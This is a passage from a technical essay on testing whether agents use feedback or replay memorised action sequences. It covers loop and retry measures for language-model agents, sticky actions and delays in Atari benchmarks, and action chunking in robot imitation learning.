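The Loop Ratio needs only a log, so *TIDE* could also calculate it from other researchers' recordings of agents that operate computers and phones. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, one version of the UI-TARS agent scored 5.3 out of 100 on runs with loops and 26.3 on runs without. Harder tasks may produce both loops and failures, so the difference doesn't measure the damage loops do. About half of this agent's loop actions were clicks. If a click misses its button, the screen stays the same, and the agent may well notice this but still be unable to locate the button any better. *TIDE* suggests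 that locating things on the screen is the bottleneck.

*TIDE*'s other relevant measure, the Memory Index, requires a second set of runs in which the agent sees only the task and the latest observation. The score in both conditions is the Area Under Variation (AUV), which rewards solving tasks early as well as solving many of them:

AUV = (1/T) Σ (P_t + P_{t+1})/2, summed from t = 0 to T − 1

Memory Index = AUV with history − AUV without history

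*TIDE* tested models on three task sets where each observation shows the whole state, and history helped in 40 of the 51 combinations of model and task set. These results are milder than the paper's claim that a harmful influence of history is widespread on such tasks. History helped every model on the other two task sets, where observations show only part of the state.

Comparing the two measures for the same models is instructive (AUV is on a scale of 0 to 100).

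| Model | Tasks | Loop Ratio | AUV with history | Memory Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | WebShop | 36.7% | 9.6 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | FrozenLake | 37.7% | 49.0 | −0.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | FrozenLake | 1.4% | 48.8 | −21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebShop | 0.0% | 27.1 | +26.1 |

Phi-4-reasoning hardly looped on FrozenLake, yet it performed much worse with its history than without it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct spent over a third of its WebShop actions in loops but still depended on its history for most of its score. The Loop Ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent would do better without its history. The Memory Index doesn't isolate the effect of past actions either, because agents in the second set of runs lose their earlier observations as well as their past actions. Without either, an agent can't tell that it has already tried something.

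### Retries and sampling temperature

Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026), in *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, studied retries in agents built on diffusion language models. These models fill in many masked words at once, rather than writing from left to right like ordinary language models. The agents used two 8-billion-parameter models, LLaDA and iLLaDA, in four text-based environments, with a budget of 30 steps per run.

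Qiu and colleagues counted every repeat of an action, or of an alternating pair of actions, as a retry. Six identical actions in a row count as five retries, and four rounds of "A, B" count as three. They ran each agent at two sampling temperatures, 0.1 apart. The lower temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable option more often, raised the average retry rate in 21 of 24 comparisons across the two models, the four environments and three ways of choosing an action. The direction is consistent, although the comparisons are not independent because they share models and environments.

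The result shows what increases retries, but not why the model favoured retrying. Suppose a model at temperature 1.0 has a 70% chance of retrying and a 30% chance of taking a single alternative action. Lowering the temperature to 0.9 raises the chance of a retry to about 72%. The increase is the same whether the 70% came from copying earlier actions or from a reasonable reading of a vague error message.

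The retry count also leaves out the results of actions, so an agent that walks three steps down an empty corridor is counted as retrying twice. Fewer retries didn't always mean better performance, either. In one household-task setting, choosing among candidate actions by their probability led to fewer retries than taking the first valid action, but the agent solved fewer tasks.

### What a log can settle

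Repetition is often correct, as when an agent waiting for a slow job keeps checking its status. Suppose an agent that relies on feedback checks again with probability 0.95 when it reads "running", and so does an agent that just continues its own pattern. Twenty checks in a row are then equally likely from either agent, so they don't help tell the two apart.

Logs are most informative at the turn after the status changes to "finished". If the first agent checks again at that turn with probability 0.05 and the second still does so with probability 0.95, one more check multiplies the odds in favor of the second agent by 19. A tester should therefore look at what the agent did after the observation changed and give less weight to the total number of repeats. If an agent stops on time in many runs, and the job took a different length of time in each, it almost certainly uses the status message,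 because a fixed pattern of actions could not stop at the right time in every run.

An agent that keeps acting after it receives the message "finished" has failed to respond to feedback, but the log doesn't show why. It may have followed its own pattern of actions, misread the message or misunderstood the task. The cause is even harder to identify when observations are uninformative. If every attempt returns "request failed" with no details, an agent that relies entirely on the latest observation sees the same input each time and has no basis for acting differently. This agent is fully closed-loop, but it will stay stuck unless it uses its action history. Repeated actions can therefore result from too little reliance on past actions as well as too much.

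Sometimes logs cannot separate the two kinds of agent at all, as with the two corridor agents when both start from cell 1. If the environment is deterministic and every run starts in the same way, each observation is a function of the actions before it:

o_t = f(a_0, …, a_{t−1})

Any rule that uses the observations then has an equivalent that uses only the actions.

If the same tool call happens to succeed in some runs and fail in others, and the transcripts are otherwise identical, then a consistent difference in the next action must come from the result. This comparison is as good as an experiment, as long as the transcripts contain everything the model read and the runs use the same model and settings. But matching transcripts are rare after the first few turns, because small differences in wording accumulate.

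Testers therefore have to create the comparison themselves. De Haan and colleagues point out that with n inputs, there are 2^n sets of inputs that might cause the expert's actions, and demonstrations alone cannot in general identify the right one. In the dashboard example, someone would have to switch the brake light on by hand and see whether the driver brakes.

Qiu and colleagues ran a comparable test on 208 recorded situations in which an agent had retried an action. They kept the transcript fixed, replaced the task with ten others in turn, and compared the model's scores for the retry and for one alternative action. Changing the task reversed LLaDA's preference in 6.6% of cases, compared with 44.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model. The Qwen figure may overstate its sensitivity to the task, because Qwen itself had picked the alternative actions. Still, LLaDA's preference depended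 little on the task, which nobody could have learned from the original logs. Because the observations never changed, the test doesn't measure how much the error messages mattered.

Varying the initial state is sometimes enough to find inputs that accompany an expert's actions without causing them. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) did this in two simulated control tasks, then hid those inputs from the policy. On both tasks, the resulting policy came close to one from which the researchers had removed the misleading inputs by hand.

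## Making the environment repeat the agent's last action

A tester can create the comparison missing from logs by changing which action the environment executes. The best-known version comes from research on old video games, where some agents reached high scores by replaying a fixed series of button presses.

### Games that never vary

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets programs play dozens of games from the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The agent usually receives only the picture on the screen, chooses among up to 18 joystick actions, and tries to maximize its score. The original console had no source of randomness. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that almost every game starts from the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome. A series of actions that scores 5,000 points once will therefore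 score the same every time.

The Brute is an algorithm that exploits this. It builds a tree of everything that has happened in its games. Each node is a history, meaning all the actions and observations since the game began, and each branch is an action it could take next. After a game, the Brute works backwards from the last node and updates the value of every action on the path:

q(h, a) = r + max_b q(h′, b)

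Here r is the reward for taking action a after history h, h′ is the history that results, and b stands for the actions available next. Actions the Brute has never tried have a value of −∞. One trial of an action is enough because the result never changes, so q(h, a) is the highest total reward the Brute has found so far from that point on. In the next game, it takes the highest-valued action at each node, but occasionally tries a random one in case it is better. It does this less often at nodes it has visited many times, so it mostly keeps the opening of its best game and experiments later.

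The Brute stores the frames it receives and uses them only as labels in its tree, so two frames that differ by one pixel lead to unrelated nodes. In a deterministic game, the same series of actions always produces the same frames, so the tree amounts to a list of button sequences and their scores.

### The sticky-action rule

Machado and colleagues added randomness to the ALE through sticky actions. At each time step the agent chooses an action a_t, and the environment executes A_t:

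A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς

A_t = A_{t−1} with probability ς

The parameter ς is the stickiness, set to 0.25. A_{t−1} is the last action the environment executed, which may differ from the last action the agent chose. If the agent has been moving left and now chooses "right", it has a 25% chance of moving left again. If it does move left and still chooses "right" at the next step, it again has a 25% chance of moving left.

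The probability that the old action runs for exactly k extra steps is ς^k(1 − ς). (Machado and colleagues print this formula with the two probabilities swapped.) With ς = 0.25, the new action starts at once 75% of the time, one step late 19%, and two steps late 5%. The average delay is a third of a step. Stickiness makes no difference when the agent chooses the action that the environment has just executed, because both branches of the rule give the same action.

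A memorised sequence is therefore at risk only where the action changes. In a sequence of ten actions that each differ from the one before, there are nine changes, and the probability that all nine happen on time is

0.75^9 ≈ 0.075

or 7.5%. With 50 changes, it is less than one in a million. A five-minute game contains 3,600 decisions if the agent chooses an action every five frames, so a long memorised game has almost no chance of running exactly as recorded.

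Agents commonly choose an action only every few frames, which is known as frame skipping. In these experiments, each choice lasts for a block of five frames, but the sticky rule applies at every frame. Once the environment has executed the new action, that action continues for the rest of the block, because the sticky rule can now only repeat the new action. The new action fills all five frames 75% of the time and at least four of them 94% of the time. The old action fills the whole block in only one of 1,024 changes. On average, a change of action is delayed by a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds of play.

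Most disturbances are therefore tiny. The 7.5% is the chance of no delay at all, and whether a short delay matters depends on the game and the agent. Even a short delay can disrupt the Brute, because it treats any altered frame as a new situation. Replaying a recording might still work when many actions start late, since, as Machado and colleagues note, individual actions have little effect in most Atari games.

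They preferred this rule to a random delay because it gives the agent a chance to stop an earlier action. In Q*bert, a character hops around a pyramid and loses a life if it jumps off the edge. Under sticky actions, an agent can switch to doing nothing before it lands near the edge, and the old movement will probably have stopped by the time it lands. Under a random delay, the old movement continues until the delay ends, whatever the agent chooses.

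### What stickiness did to the scores

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN (Deep Q-Networks), which trains a neural network that uses the four latest frames to estimate the future score for each action. Each agent played for 50 million frames, and the table gives its average score over the last 100 games.

| Game | Brute, no stickiness | Brute, stickiness 0.25 | DQN, no stickiness | DQN, stickiness 0.25 |
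|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without stickiness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, but far less in the other three games. With stickiness, it lost at least 62% of its score in every game and scored below DQN in all five. DQN never lost more than 11%. The DQN averages come from only five training runs, and none of DQN's changes is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

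They also tested Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, a simpler method that scores each action using hand-designed features of the screen. Its average score over 24 runs fell by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. The drop in Space Invaders, from 723 to 583, is far larger than chance would explain. Machado and colleagues describe the Brute as the only algorithm that stickiness affected substantially. That is fair as a comparison, but Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST lost points even though it was not replaying a sequence, most likely because stickiness made these games harder to play or to learn.

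The Brute isn't a pure open-loop agent either. When a repeated action changes the next frame, the Brute reaches a node it has never visited, where every action has a value of −∞, and it chooses at random from then on. Its behaviour changes with the observation, so it would score well above zero on the sensitivity measure S. But nothing it learns after one history carries over to a similar one. The version in this experiment also estimated how often each outcome followed an action, so in principle it could learn a random game by playing every variation many times. But even ten different actions in a row can turn into 2^9 = 512 different executed sequences.

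The experiment therefore shows that stickiness defeats this kind of memorisation. It doesn't measure what happens to an agent that plays its sequence of actions regardless of what the screen shows.

### Stickiness in training and in testing

The table compares agents that trained and played under the same rule. The Brute got its low scores after learning from 50 million frames of sticky play, so they show what the algorithm can learn under stickiness. To test whether a trained agent relies on a fixed sequence of actions, one would train it without stickiness and then turn stickiness on.

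Machado and colleagues reproduce results from a 2015 study by Hausknecht and Stone that used HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks instead of training them step by step. One set of agents evolved in deterministic games and another in games with some randomness. Both sets then played 61 games under increasing amounts of disturbance, and one of the disturbances was equivalent to sticky actions. The agents evolved in deterministic games did significantly worse under several mild disturbances. The other agents held up better but scored lower without disturbance.

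This version of the test is closer to the question about feedback, but its results can also be ambiguous. An agent trained only on undisturbed games has encountered a narrow range of situations. After a sticky action, it may read the screen correctly and still act badly because the situation is new to it. Training with stickiness removes this problem but may also teach the agent to use feedback it would otherwise have ignored. A good score afterwards is therefore evidence only about the agent trained with stickiness.

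### Other ways of adding randomness

Researchers had tried several other ways to discourage memorisation before sticky actions, and Machado and colleagues compare them. Two vary only the start of the game. With random no-op starts, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps between 0 and k. This defeats the simplest fixed sequence, as starting in cell 2 defeats the sequence agent in the corridor, but it makes no difference in Freeway. With human starts, the game begins at one of several points taken from a person's play. These points can put the agent in very different situations, but the choice of points affects the scores. For example, an agent that starts late in a game of Pong cannot reach the maximum of 21 points possible in a full game.

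In both cases the rest of the game remains deterministic. No-op starts create at most k + 1 openings, so an agent that recognises the opening can memorise one action sequence for each. Algorithms like the Brute therefore still do well.

The other methods disturb the agent throughout the game. Random action noise occasionally replaces the agent's choice with a random legal action. This can be much harsher than sticky actions, which only repeat something the agent recently chose, because a single random hop in Q*bert may be fatal. Random frame skips, which OpenAI's Gym toolkit used, make each action last for a random number of frames. They are the closest alternative to sticky actions, but the agent cannot react to anything that happens before the action ends, and its new action always begins immediately. The last option is to keep the game running while the agent chooses, so that ordinary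 communication delays add the randomness. But other laboratories could not reproduce the results on different hardware, and if communication is fast enough, the game becomes deterministic again.

### Later results on Atari

Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) used *Dopamine*, a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, to compare DQN with Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN. Both agents read the screen. Stickiness typically lowered their scores, though Rainbow seemed to do better with it in Space Invaders. Rainbow scored higher than DQN with or without stickiness.

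In a comparison of four agents on Seaquest, C51 led by a wide margin under the settings from the original publications, while IQN led under Dopamine's default settings, which include sticky actions. But the defaults also changed how often the agents tried random actions and when a training episode ended, so sticky actions may not have caused the change in ranking.

Go-Explore deliberately uses memorised action sequences and then turns them into something more robust. In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), the algorithm first searches a game without sticky actions. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, restores the emulator to one of them, takes up to 100 random actions from there, and saves the best action sequence leading to each new situation. It chooses to repeat its previous action 95% of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction,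 whereas sticky actions override the agent's choice.

The search produces high-scoring sequences but no policy for handling a disturbance. In a second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues used the sequences as demonstrations to train a neural network, which they trained and tested with stickiness switched on, in 11 games that were difficult for earlier algorithms. In seven of them, the network's average score with stickiness was higher than the sequences had achieved without it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score rose from 24,758 to 43,791. The network matched the sequences' score in Freeway and scored lower in the other three games, with the largest drop in Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588.

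These pairs of scores don't isolate how much stickiness lowers the score, because the second phase also improved the play and used ten sequences at once. They do show that a memorised sequence can be useful for training a policy that copes with disturbances. Some sequences may depend on lucky timing that no policy can repeat reliably when actions stick. Ecoffet and colleagues did not find this a major obstacle, but they also built a version of Go-Explore that searches with a trained policy and can therefore include stickiness from the start.

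Because of sticky actions, the comparison left out earlier results that researchers had obtained only with no-op starts. In Pitfall, none of the earlier algorithms it included had scored any points with sticky actions, although some algorithms had done so without them.

### Random pushes in a grid

Atari agents differ in many ways besides their use of feedback. The grid-world experiment with random pushes in *Variational Intrinsic Control* is a cleaner comparison, because the open-loop and closed-loop agents used the same learning algorithm and differed only in that the open-loop agent's network received the start and end states but nothing in between. Each agent learned a set of options, which are policies with a rule for when to stop.

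The score, roughly the number of end states the agent can reach, is exp(I), where

I = H(end state) − H(end state | option)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large if the agent's options lead to many different places, and the second is small if each option leads to the same place every time it is used. An agent that could reach any of 50 cells without error, and chose each equally often, would score 50.

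The gap between the two agents grew with the size of the grid and the length of the options. In a 9-by-9 grid of four rooms with nine-step options, the open-loop agent scored 2.4 and the closed-loop agent 8.4. The scores were 3.3 and 19.0 in a 15-by-15 version with 15-step options, and 4.7 and 45.9 in a 25-by-25 version. Each push adds to the open-loop agent's uncertainty about its position, while the closed-loop agent can correct its course.

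But the pushes also greatly lowered the closed-loop agent's score. It was only about 11% of the roughly 403 end states that the same algorithm reached without pushes in a four-room grid of the same size. Even a perfect controller would score somewhat lower with pushes, because the last push comes after its last move. A tester who had only the closed-loop agent's two scores might conclude that it had been following a fixed sequence.

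A second grid world in the same paper makes feedback even more necessary. Its cells form a checkerboard, and the only safe moves are left and right on half of the cells and up and down on the other half. An unsafe move sends the agent to a corner where it stays stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, so an agent that doesn't check its position soon loses track of which moves are safe. An open-loop agent could reliably reach fewer places as its action sequences got longer. The closed-loop agent learned to move around the board safely.

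### What a change in score can mean

In the corridor, stickiness can fail to distinguish the position agent from the sequence agent. Suppose the environment has a stickiness of 0.25 and always executes the first action as chosen. Both agents step right four times and then choose "wait" in cell 5. With probability 0.25, the environment repeats "right" and the agent leaves the corridor. Both agents score 0.75 on average, and no other policy can do better.

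With a sixth cell and a "left" action added, a position agent that overshoots on turn five can try to step back on turn six, which works 75% of the time. Its average score rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.94, while the sequence agent's stays at 0.75. The test separates the two agents only if the position agent can correct the overshoot and has enough turns left to do so.

Stickiness also gives a good agent a reason to track its past actions. In an ordinary Atari game, the next state depends on the current state and the chosen action. With stickiness, it also depends on the last action executed, which becomes part of the state. In the original corridor, an agent that chooses "wait" in cell 5 has a 25% risk of repeating "right" if that was the last action executed, and no such risk if the last action was "wait", although the sensor reads 5 in both cases.

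The agent has access to the actions it chose but may have to infer from its observations which actions the environment executed. If it has chosen "wait" once since moving right, there is a 25% chance that the last executed action was still "right", and if it has chosen "wait" twice, the chance is about 6%. An agent trained with stickiness may therefore use its action history because it helps the agent infer which action the environment last executed.

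An agent can also keep a stable score under sticky actions without using feedback. Sticky actions have no effect on an agent that holds down one button throughout the game, and they have little effect on a copycat policy. If the policy changes its action on only 5% of steps, stickiness of 0.25 alters fewer than 2% of the actions it chooses. A simulated car that stays stopped at a green light will pass the test, because repeating "don't accelerate" changes nothing. Sticky actions are good at exposing long memorised sequences with many changes, but they tend to miss an agent that keeps doing the same thing.

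Testers can learn more from the same runs by looking at the agent's next choice instead of its score. The environment decides at random whether an action sticks, so each decision is a small experiment. Suppose the agent has received the same observations and chosen the same actions up to some step in two sets of runs, but the last action stuck in only one set. If the agent's record contains only the actions it chose, the transcripts match until the new observation, which rarely happens in ordinary logs, and any consistent difference in the next choice comes from that observation. The sequence agent would show no difference, and the position agent would show one whenever the new cell number required a different action. This works even in the original corridor if the tester makes an early action stick, for example by starting both agents with "wait" as the last executed action.

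The same idea can be applied to language-model agents by having the harness run the previous tool call again in place of the new one. Tool calls often differ from one turn to the next, so a stickiness of 0.25 would leave only 7.5% of ten-call runs undisturbed. Overriding a single call at a chosen turn would give a clearer result. The repeated call must be safe to run twice, such as a search or a file read, and not a payment. The tester must also decide what the transcript shows. If it shows the call that actually ran, the agent can see the override. If it shows the new call with the repeated call's result, the agent receives a false report of what its action did, which makes it a different test.

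## Delaying or withholding observations

An observation describes the environment at one moment. If the next one arrives late or not at all, the agent has to work out what has changed since then, including changes caused by its own actions. Delays and blackouts therefore test more directly than sticky actions whether an agent can use its action history to bring an old observation up to date, because they limit what the agent knows, while sticky actions interfere with what it does.

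### A constant delay

With a constant observation delay of d steps, the agent receives o_{t−d} instead of o_t at step t. Suppose the delay is two steps and the agent receives the reading "3". It has stepped right twice since the sensor took that reading, so it is now in cell 5. To work out its current position, the agent needs both the reading and the record of its two moves.

A third agent for the five-cell corridor, the tracking agent, adds the moves it has made since the latest reading to that reading on every turn, then follows the position agent's rule. The table shows what all three agents score when readings arrive on time or one turn late. All three step right on the first turn, before any late reading arrives.

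| Start | Readings | Position agent | Sequence agent | Tracking agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | On time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cell 1 | One turn late | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cell 2 | On time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 2 | One turn late | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the agents start from cell 1, the delay doesn't change the score of the tracking agent, which works out its position, or of the sequence agent, which ignores its sensor. The tester has to vary something else, such as the starting cell, to tell them apart.

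The sum generalises. If the environment is fully observable, the agent only has to remember

x_t = (o_{t−d}, a_{t−d}, …, a_{t−1})

which is the last observation it received and the d actions it has taken since. This is the augmented state. Nothing before o_{t−d} matters, because that observation already gives the full state at the time. The actions since then determine how likely each possible current state is. The next observation to arrive depends only on o_{t−d} and a_{t−d}, which are both in x_t, so x_t also contains everything the agent needs to predict x_{t+1}. A problem with a constant delay is therefore an ordinary decision problem with a larger state, and ordinary learning methods apply to it.

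The difficulty is that a delay of d steps multiplies the number of states by |A|^d, where |A| is the number of possible actions. With 18 joystick actions and a delay of five steps, there are about 1.9 million possible action sequences for every observation.

Many of these combinations imply the same current position, so testers can check whether an agent treats them alike. With a two-step delay, a reading of "3" followed by two rights, "4" followed by a right and a wait, and "5" followed by two waits all put the agent in cell 5. The tracking agent waits in all three cases. An agent that treats old readings as current responds to the reading, while one that follows its own record responds to the number of rights.

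The score alone is harder to interpret, because a delay can hurt even a perfect agent. Suppose each step to the right fails 10% of the time. If the latest reading is "3" and the agent has tried to move right twice since it was taken, the agent is in cell 5 with probability 0.81, in cell 4 with probability 0.18 and in cell 3 with probability 0.01. A lower score under delay can reflect this unavoidable uncertainty, poor tracking or a habit of treating old readings as current. In a small environment, the tester can calculate the best possible score under the delay and compare the agent's score with it. It also matters whether the agent trained with the delay. An agent trained without it may never have needed its past actions and may not receive them as input.

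### When observations stop

During a blackout, the observation delay grows by one with every step. *Lights out* trains agents for blackouts in a grid maze, where a mask marks the cells in which they receive no observation. The agents use a modified version of DQN, the network that estimates future scores in the Atari experiments.

When the agent can see, one part of its network turns the state into a summary, h_0. When it can't, a second part updates the summary after each action, so that h_1 stands for the situation after one blind step, h_2 after two, and so on. From these summaries the network predicts the reward r_k of each step and the value v_n of the situation it expects to reach. The value of a sequence of n actions from state s is then

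Q(s, a_0, …, a_{n−1}) = Σ γ^k r_k + γ^n v_n, summed from k = 0 to n − 1

with γ again the discount factor. The summary does the job of the augmented state, since the network builds it from the last observation and the actions since.

During training, the agent loses its observations at random for n steps at a time. After each blind step, the loss compares the agent's value estimate with the one it would have made had it seen the state it reached. The loss also includes the error in the predicted rewards. The mazes include an open room with many routes through it, a zigzag path and a series of forks where a wrong turn leads far from the goal. The trained agents coped with longer blind stretches than those in training.

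That is good evidence that the agents can continue without observations, but weaker evidence of tracking. The start, the goal and the dark cells stay in the same places, so an agent could also get through by memorising the moves from the edge of each dark area to its exit. A blackout also doesn't test whether the agent uses its observations once they return. One could test this by moving the agent a few cells during the blackout and checking whether it corrects its course afterwards.

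### Robot policies that look less often

Many robot policies act for several steps without a new observation. In action chunking, a policy receives one observation, outputs a sequence of actions (a chunk), and executes some or all of them before receiving the next observation. If it executes all of a 25-step chunk, the last action is based on an observation that is 24 steps old.

In Park and Levine's experiment with unlimited demonstrations, choosing actions in 25-step chunks worked far better than choosing one action at a time, which almost always failed, although one would expect chunking to make a robot clumsier. The two tasks were putting a block in a set place and moving a disk from one peg to another.

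The demonstrations came from a program that imitates how people demonstrate such tasks. It picks random waypoints, grasping angles, speeds and strategies, combines them into a smooth movement, and sometimes includes a mistake and a recovery. Chunks had a much smaller advantage on two older benchmarks with machine-generated demonstrations, in which movements are less correlated from one moment to the next. This suggests that the failure depends on the demonstrations.

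Park and Levine tested two explanations. One is compounding error. A small mistake takes the arm somewhere the demonstrations never went, where the policy makes a larger mistake, and a policy that chooses more often has more chances to make mistakes. The other is that the demonstrations are non-Markovian, meaning the demonstrator's next action depends on more than the current state. For example, a person may be partway through a plan that the state doesn't reveal.

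To test the first explanation, they used a policy with a random delay, which chose a new action at every step based on the state from zero to nine steps earlier. Its strong performance on the block task suggests that choosing at every step was not the whole problem, though it did not perform as well as chunks.

To test the second explanation, Park and Levine changed the demonstrations so that the program made a new random plan at every step and was never partway through an earlier one. This narrowed the gap between the two kinds of policy but did not close it. They conclude that both explanations may be partly right. They averaged over only two training runs per setting, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

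### Why an older observation can be more useful

Surprisingly, out-of-date information can help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who guides a robot arm to a drawer handle, pauses to make sure the grip is firm, and then pulls. The camera image hardly changes during the pause, so the latest image doesn't show how long the pause has lasted.

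Suppose the pause lasts exactly ten steps. A policy given only the current image learns to wait in front of the handle with probability 10/11. If it samples its actions, it pulls immediately 9% of the time and is still waiting after 30 steps 6% of the time. If it always takes the most probable action, it never pulls, much like the simulated cars that stopped and didn't start again. A policy given the image from ten steps ago avoids these problems, because its input shows the arm still approaching throughout the pause and first shows the arm at rest when it is time to pull.

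Lazzati and colleagues looked for this effect in Libero, a set of simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They trained a policy to predict 20 actions at a time and measured how well it predicted the demonstrator's action from observations of different ages. Observations up to 17 steps old all gave better predictions than the current one, and those ten steps (half a second) old gave the best. If the demonstrators had been Markovian, the current observation should have been at least as informative as any earlier one.

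They then let the robot act on old observations. The table gives success rates (in per cent) for policies that act on the current observation, carry out chunks of actions, use an observation with a fixed delay, or pick a random delay at every step. The two delayed policies use the same chunk-trained network but take from each chunk only the action meant for the current step.

| Tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
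|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic, Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic, Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic, Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a policy that reads a stale observation at every step does about as well as, or better than, one that executes chunks. On Robomimic, a second benchmark, a fixed delay recovers only part of chunking's advantage over acting on the current observation, while a random delay recovers most or nearly all of it. Lazzati and colleagues explain this as an ensemble effect. A chunk-trained network has in effect learned many predictors, one for each age of observation, and their errors partly cancel when the policy uses them all. The chunk and fixed-delay figures are the best over several lengths, which inflates both relative to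 acting on the current observation, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much.

Pauses are not the whole story. Across the Libero tasks, the benefit of chunks had little to do with how much better an old observation predicted the demonstrator. Some tasks improved a lot even though the current observation predicted just as well. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to compounding error, and they prove that a delay can limit it as well as a chunk can. They assume smooth, deterministic dynamics and an average prediction error of at most ε on the demonstrator's own states. Over H steps, the expected loss in the worst case grows in proportion to

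2^H × ε for a policy that acts on the current state

(k + 1)^{H/k} × ε for a policy with chunks or delays of k steps

With H = 100 and k = 10, the first factor is about 10^30 and the second about 3 × 10^10. Both are far too large to predict a success rate, but the difference illustrates why acting on an older state can help. Each mistake changes the state that the policy receives next, so an older state reflects fewer mistakes and looks more like the demonstrations. The argument only works if an old state is enough to predict what the demonstrator would do now and nothing else disturbs the robot in the meantime.

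Unlike the tracking agent, these policies receive an old observation without a record of the actions taken since, so they cannot calculate "5" from "3". They work because a demonstrator's position half a second ago usually predicts where the demonstrator is now, and they in effect act as if their own last half-second went the same way. If someone knocks the arm, a policy with a ten-step delay carries on for ten steps as though nothing had happened. It responds to feedback, but late, and doesn't rely on its action history.

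The results also held on a real robot arm. Lazzati and colleagues trained it on 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks: putting a carrot in a bowl, taking bread out of a toaster and putting a piece of sushi in a cup. Each policy had 50 attempts per task. Acting on the current observation worked poorly. A fixed delay of five steps, a third of a second, worked better but generally did worse than chunks, while a random delay matched or beat chunks. Every policy, including the one meant to act on the current observation, ran one step late. This was because a real arm keeps moving slightly while the computer works out the next action, so the researchers started each calculation early.

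Lazzati and colleagues found that delayed policies matched chunks when robots were controlled 15 to 20 times a second, but not at 50 to 60. They suspect that people adjust their movements only a few times a second, so many consecutive actions in a fast recording belong to a single decision. Park and Levine's simulated arms run at 50 steps a second, which may be why the random delay recovered only part of the gap there.

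### Is closed-loop control better after all?

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that executing long chunks of actions between observations mostly makes up for poor memory. Their policies received the two latest camera frames and always predicted 15 actions, but executed between 1 and 15 of them before observing again. For a task in which the robot had to pick up a table leg and screw it into a table top, the researchers wrote a Markovian program, whose actions depended only on information in the two frames. Policies trained on its demonstrations did best when they observed after every action. The researchers then added human habits to the program, such as hidden plans, pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg. Policies trained on this version did best with chunks of intermediate length, as did policies trained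 on human demonstrations. Three other tasks showed the same contrast between Markovian programs and people.

The policies that received observations most often failed by getting stuck in loops, as language-model agents can, even though they used feedback at every step. One robot kept hovering over the table leg and lining itself up without ever picking it up. Each attempt was a reasonable response to the latest two frames, which did not show how many attempts had come before.

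Compounding error mattered less in these experiments. With 100 Markovian demonstrations, carrying out four actions at a time worked best, but with 200 or more, the advantage of chunks had largely disappeared. Three rounds of extra training on corrected failures also made little difference to the best chunk length. These results are hard to reconcile with Park and Levine's, where a gap remained even with unlimited Markovian data. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues took the first action from a policy trained to predict 15, whereas Park and Levine's step-by-step policy learned to predict only one. This difference could matter, because Lazzati and colleagues found that training on chunks helps even when the robot carries out only the first action of each. Park and Levine's program also chose a new random plan at every step, while the Markovian program for the table was deterministic.

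Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues fixed the problem by adding memory, as expected if missing memory was the cause. With 200 human demonstrations of the table task, policies given the last 16 or 20 frames did best when they received a new observation after every one or two actions. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with human-like habits, the best long-memory policies succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. The researchers also tested two real-world tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag, with 20 attempts per setting.

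| Frames seen | Pill, 2 actions per look | Pill, 8 actions per look | Bag, 2 actions per look | Bag, 8 actions per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

The first two rows show that both robots did better when they looked less often with two frames, but more often with eight. The advantage of the best long-memory policy over the best short-memory one is less certain. For the bag, the long-memory policy succeeded 17 times and the short-memory one 16.

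Park and Levine found the opposite. When they gave policies the last 24 states as well as the current one, success could fall even with unlimited data. The policies with this history predicted the demonstrations more accurately than those without it, as one would expect of copycat policies. But Park and Levine also offer a simpler explanation, that a longer input gives a policy more ways to encounter something unfamiliar. Lazzati and colleagues also report that history usually hurts, and they blame small datasets. A lack of data can't explain Park and Levine's result, but the network design might. For the table task and the real tasks, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues used separate image encoders for recent and older frames and randomly blanked out the recent ones in training, so that the policy could not depend on them alone. However, their kitchen task needed no such measures. The disagreement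 remains unresolved because nobody has run both sets of policies on the same task.

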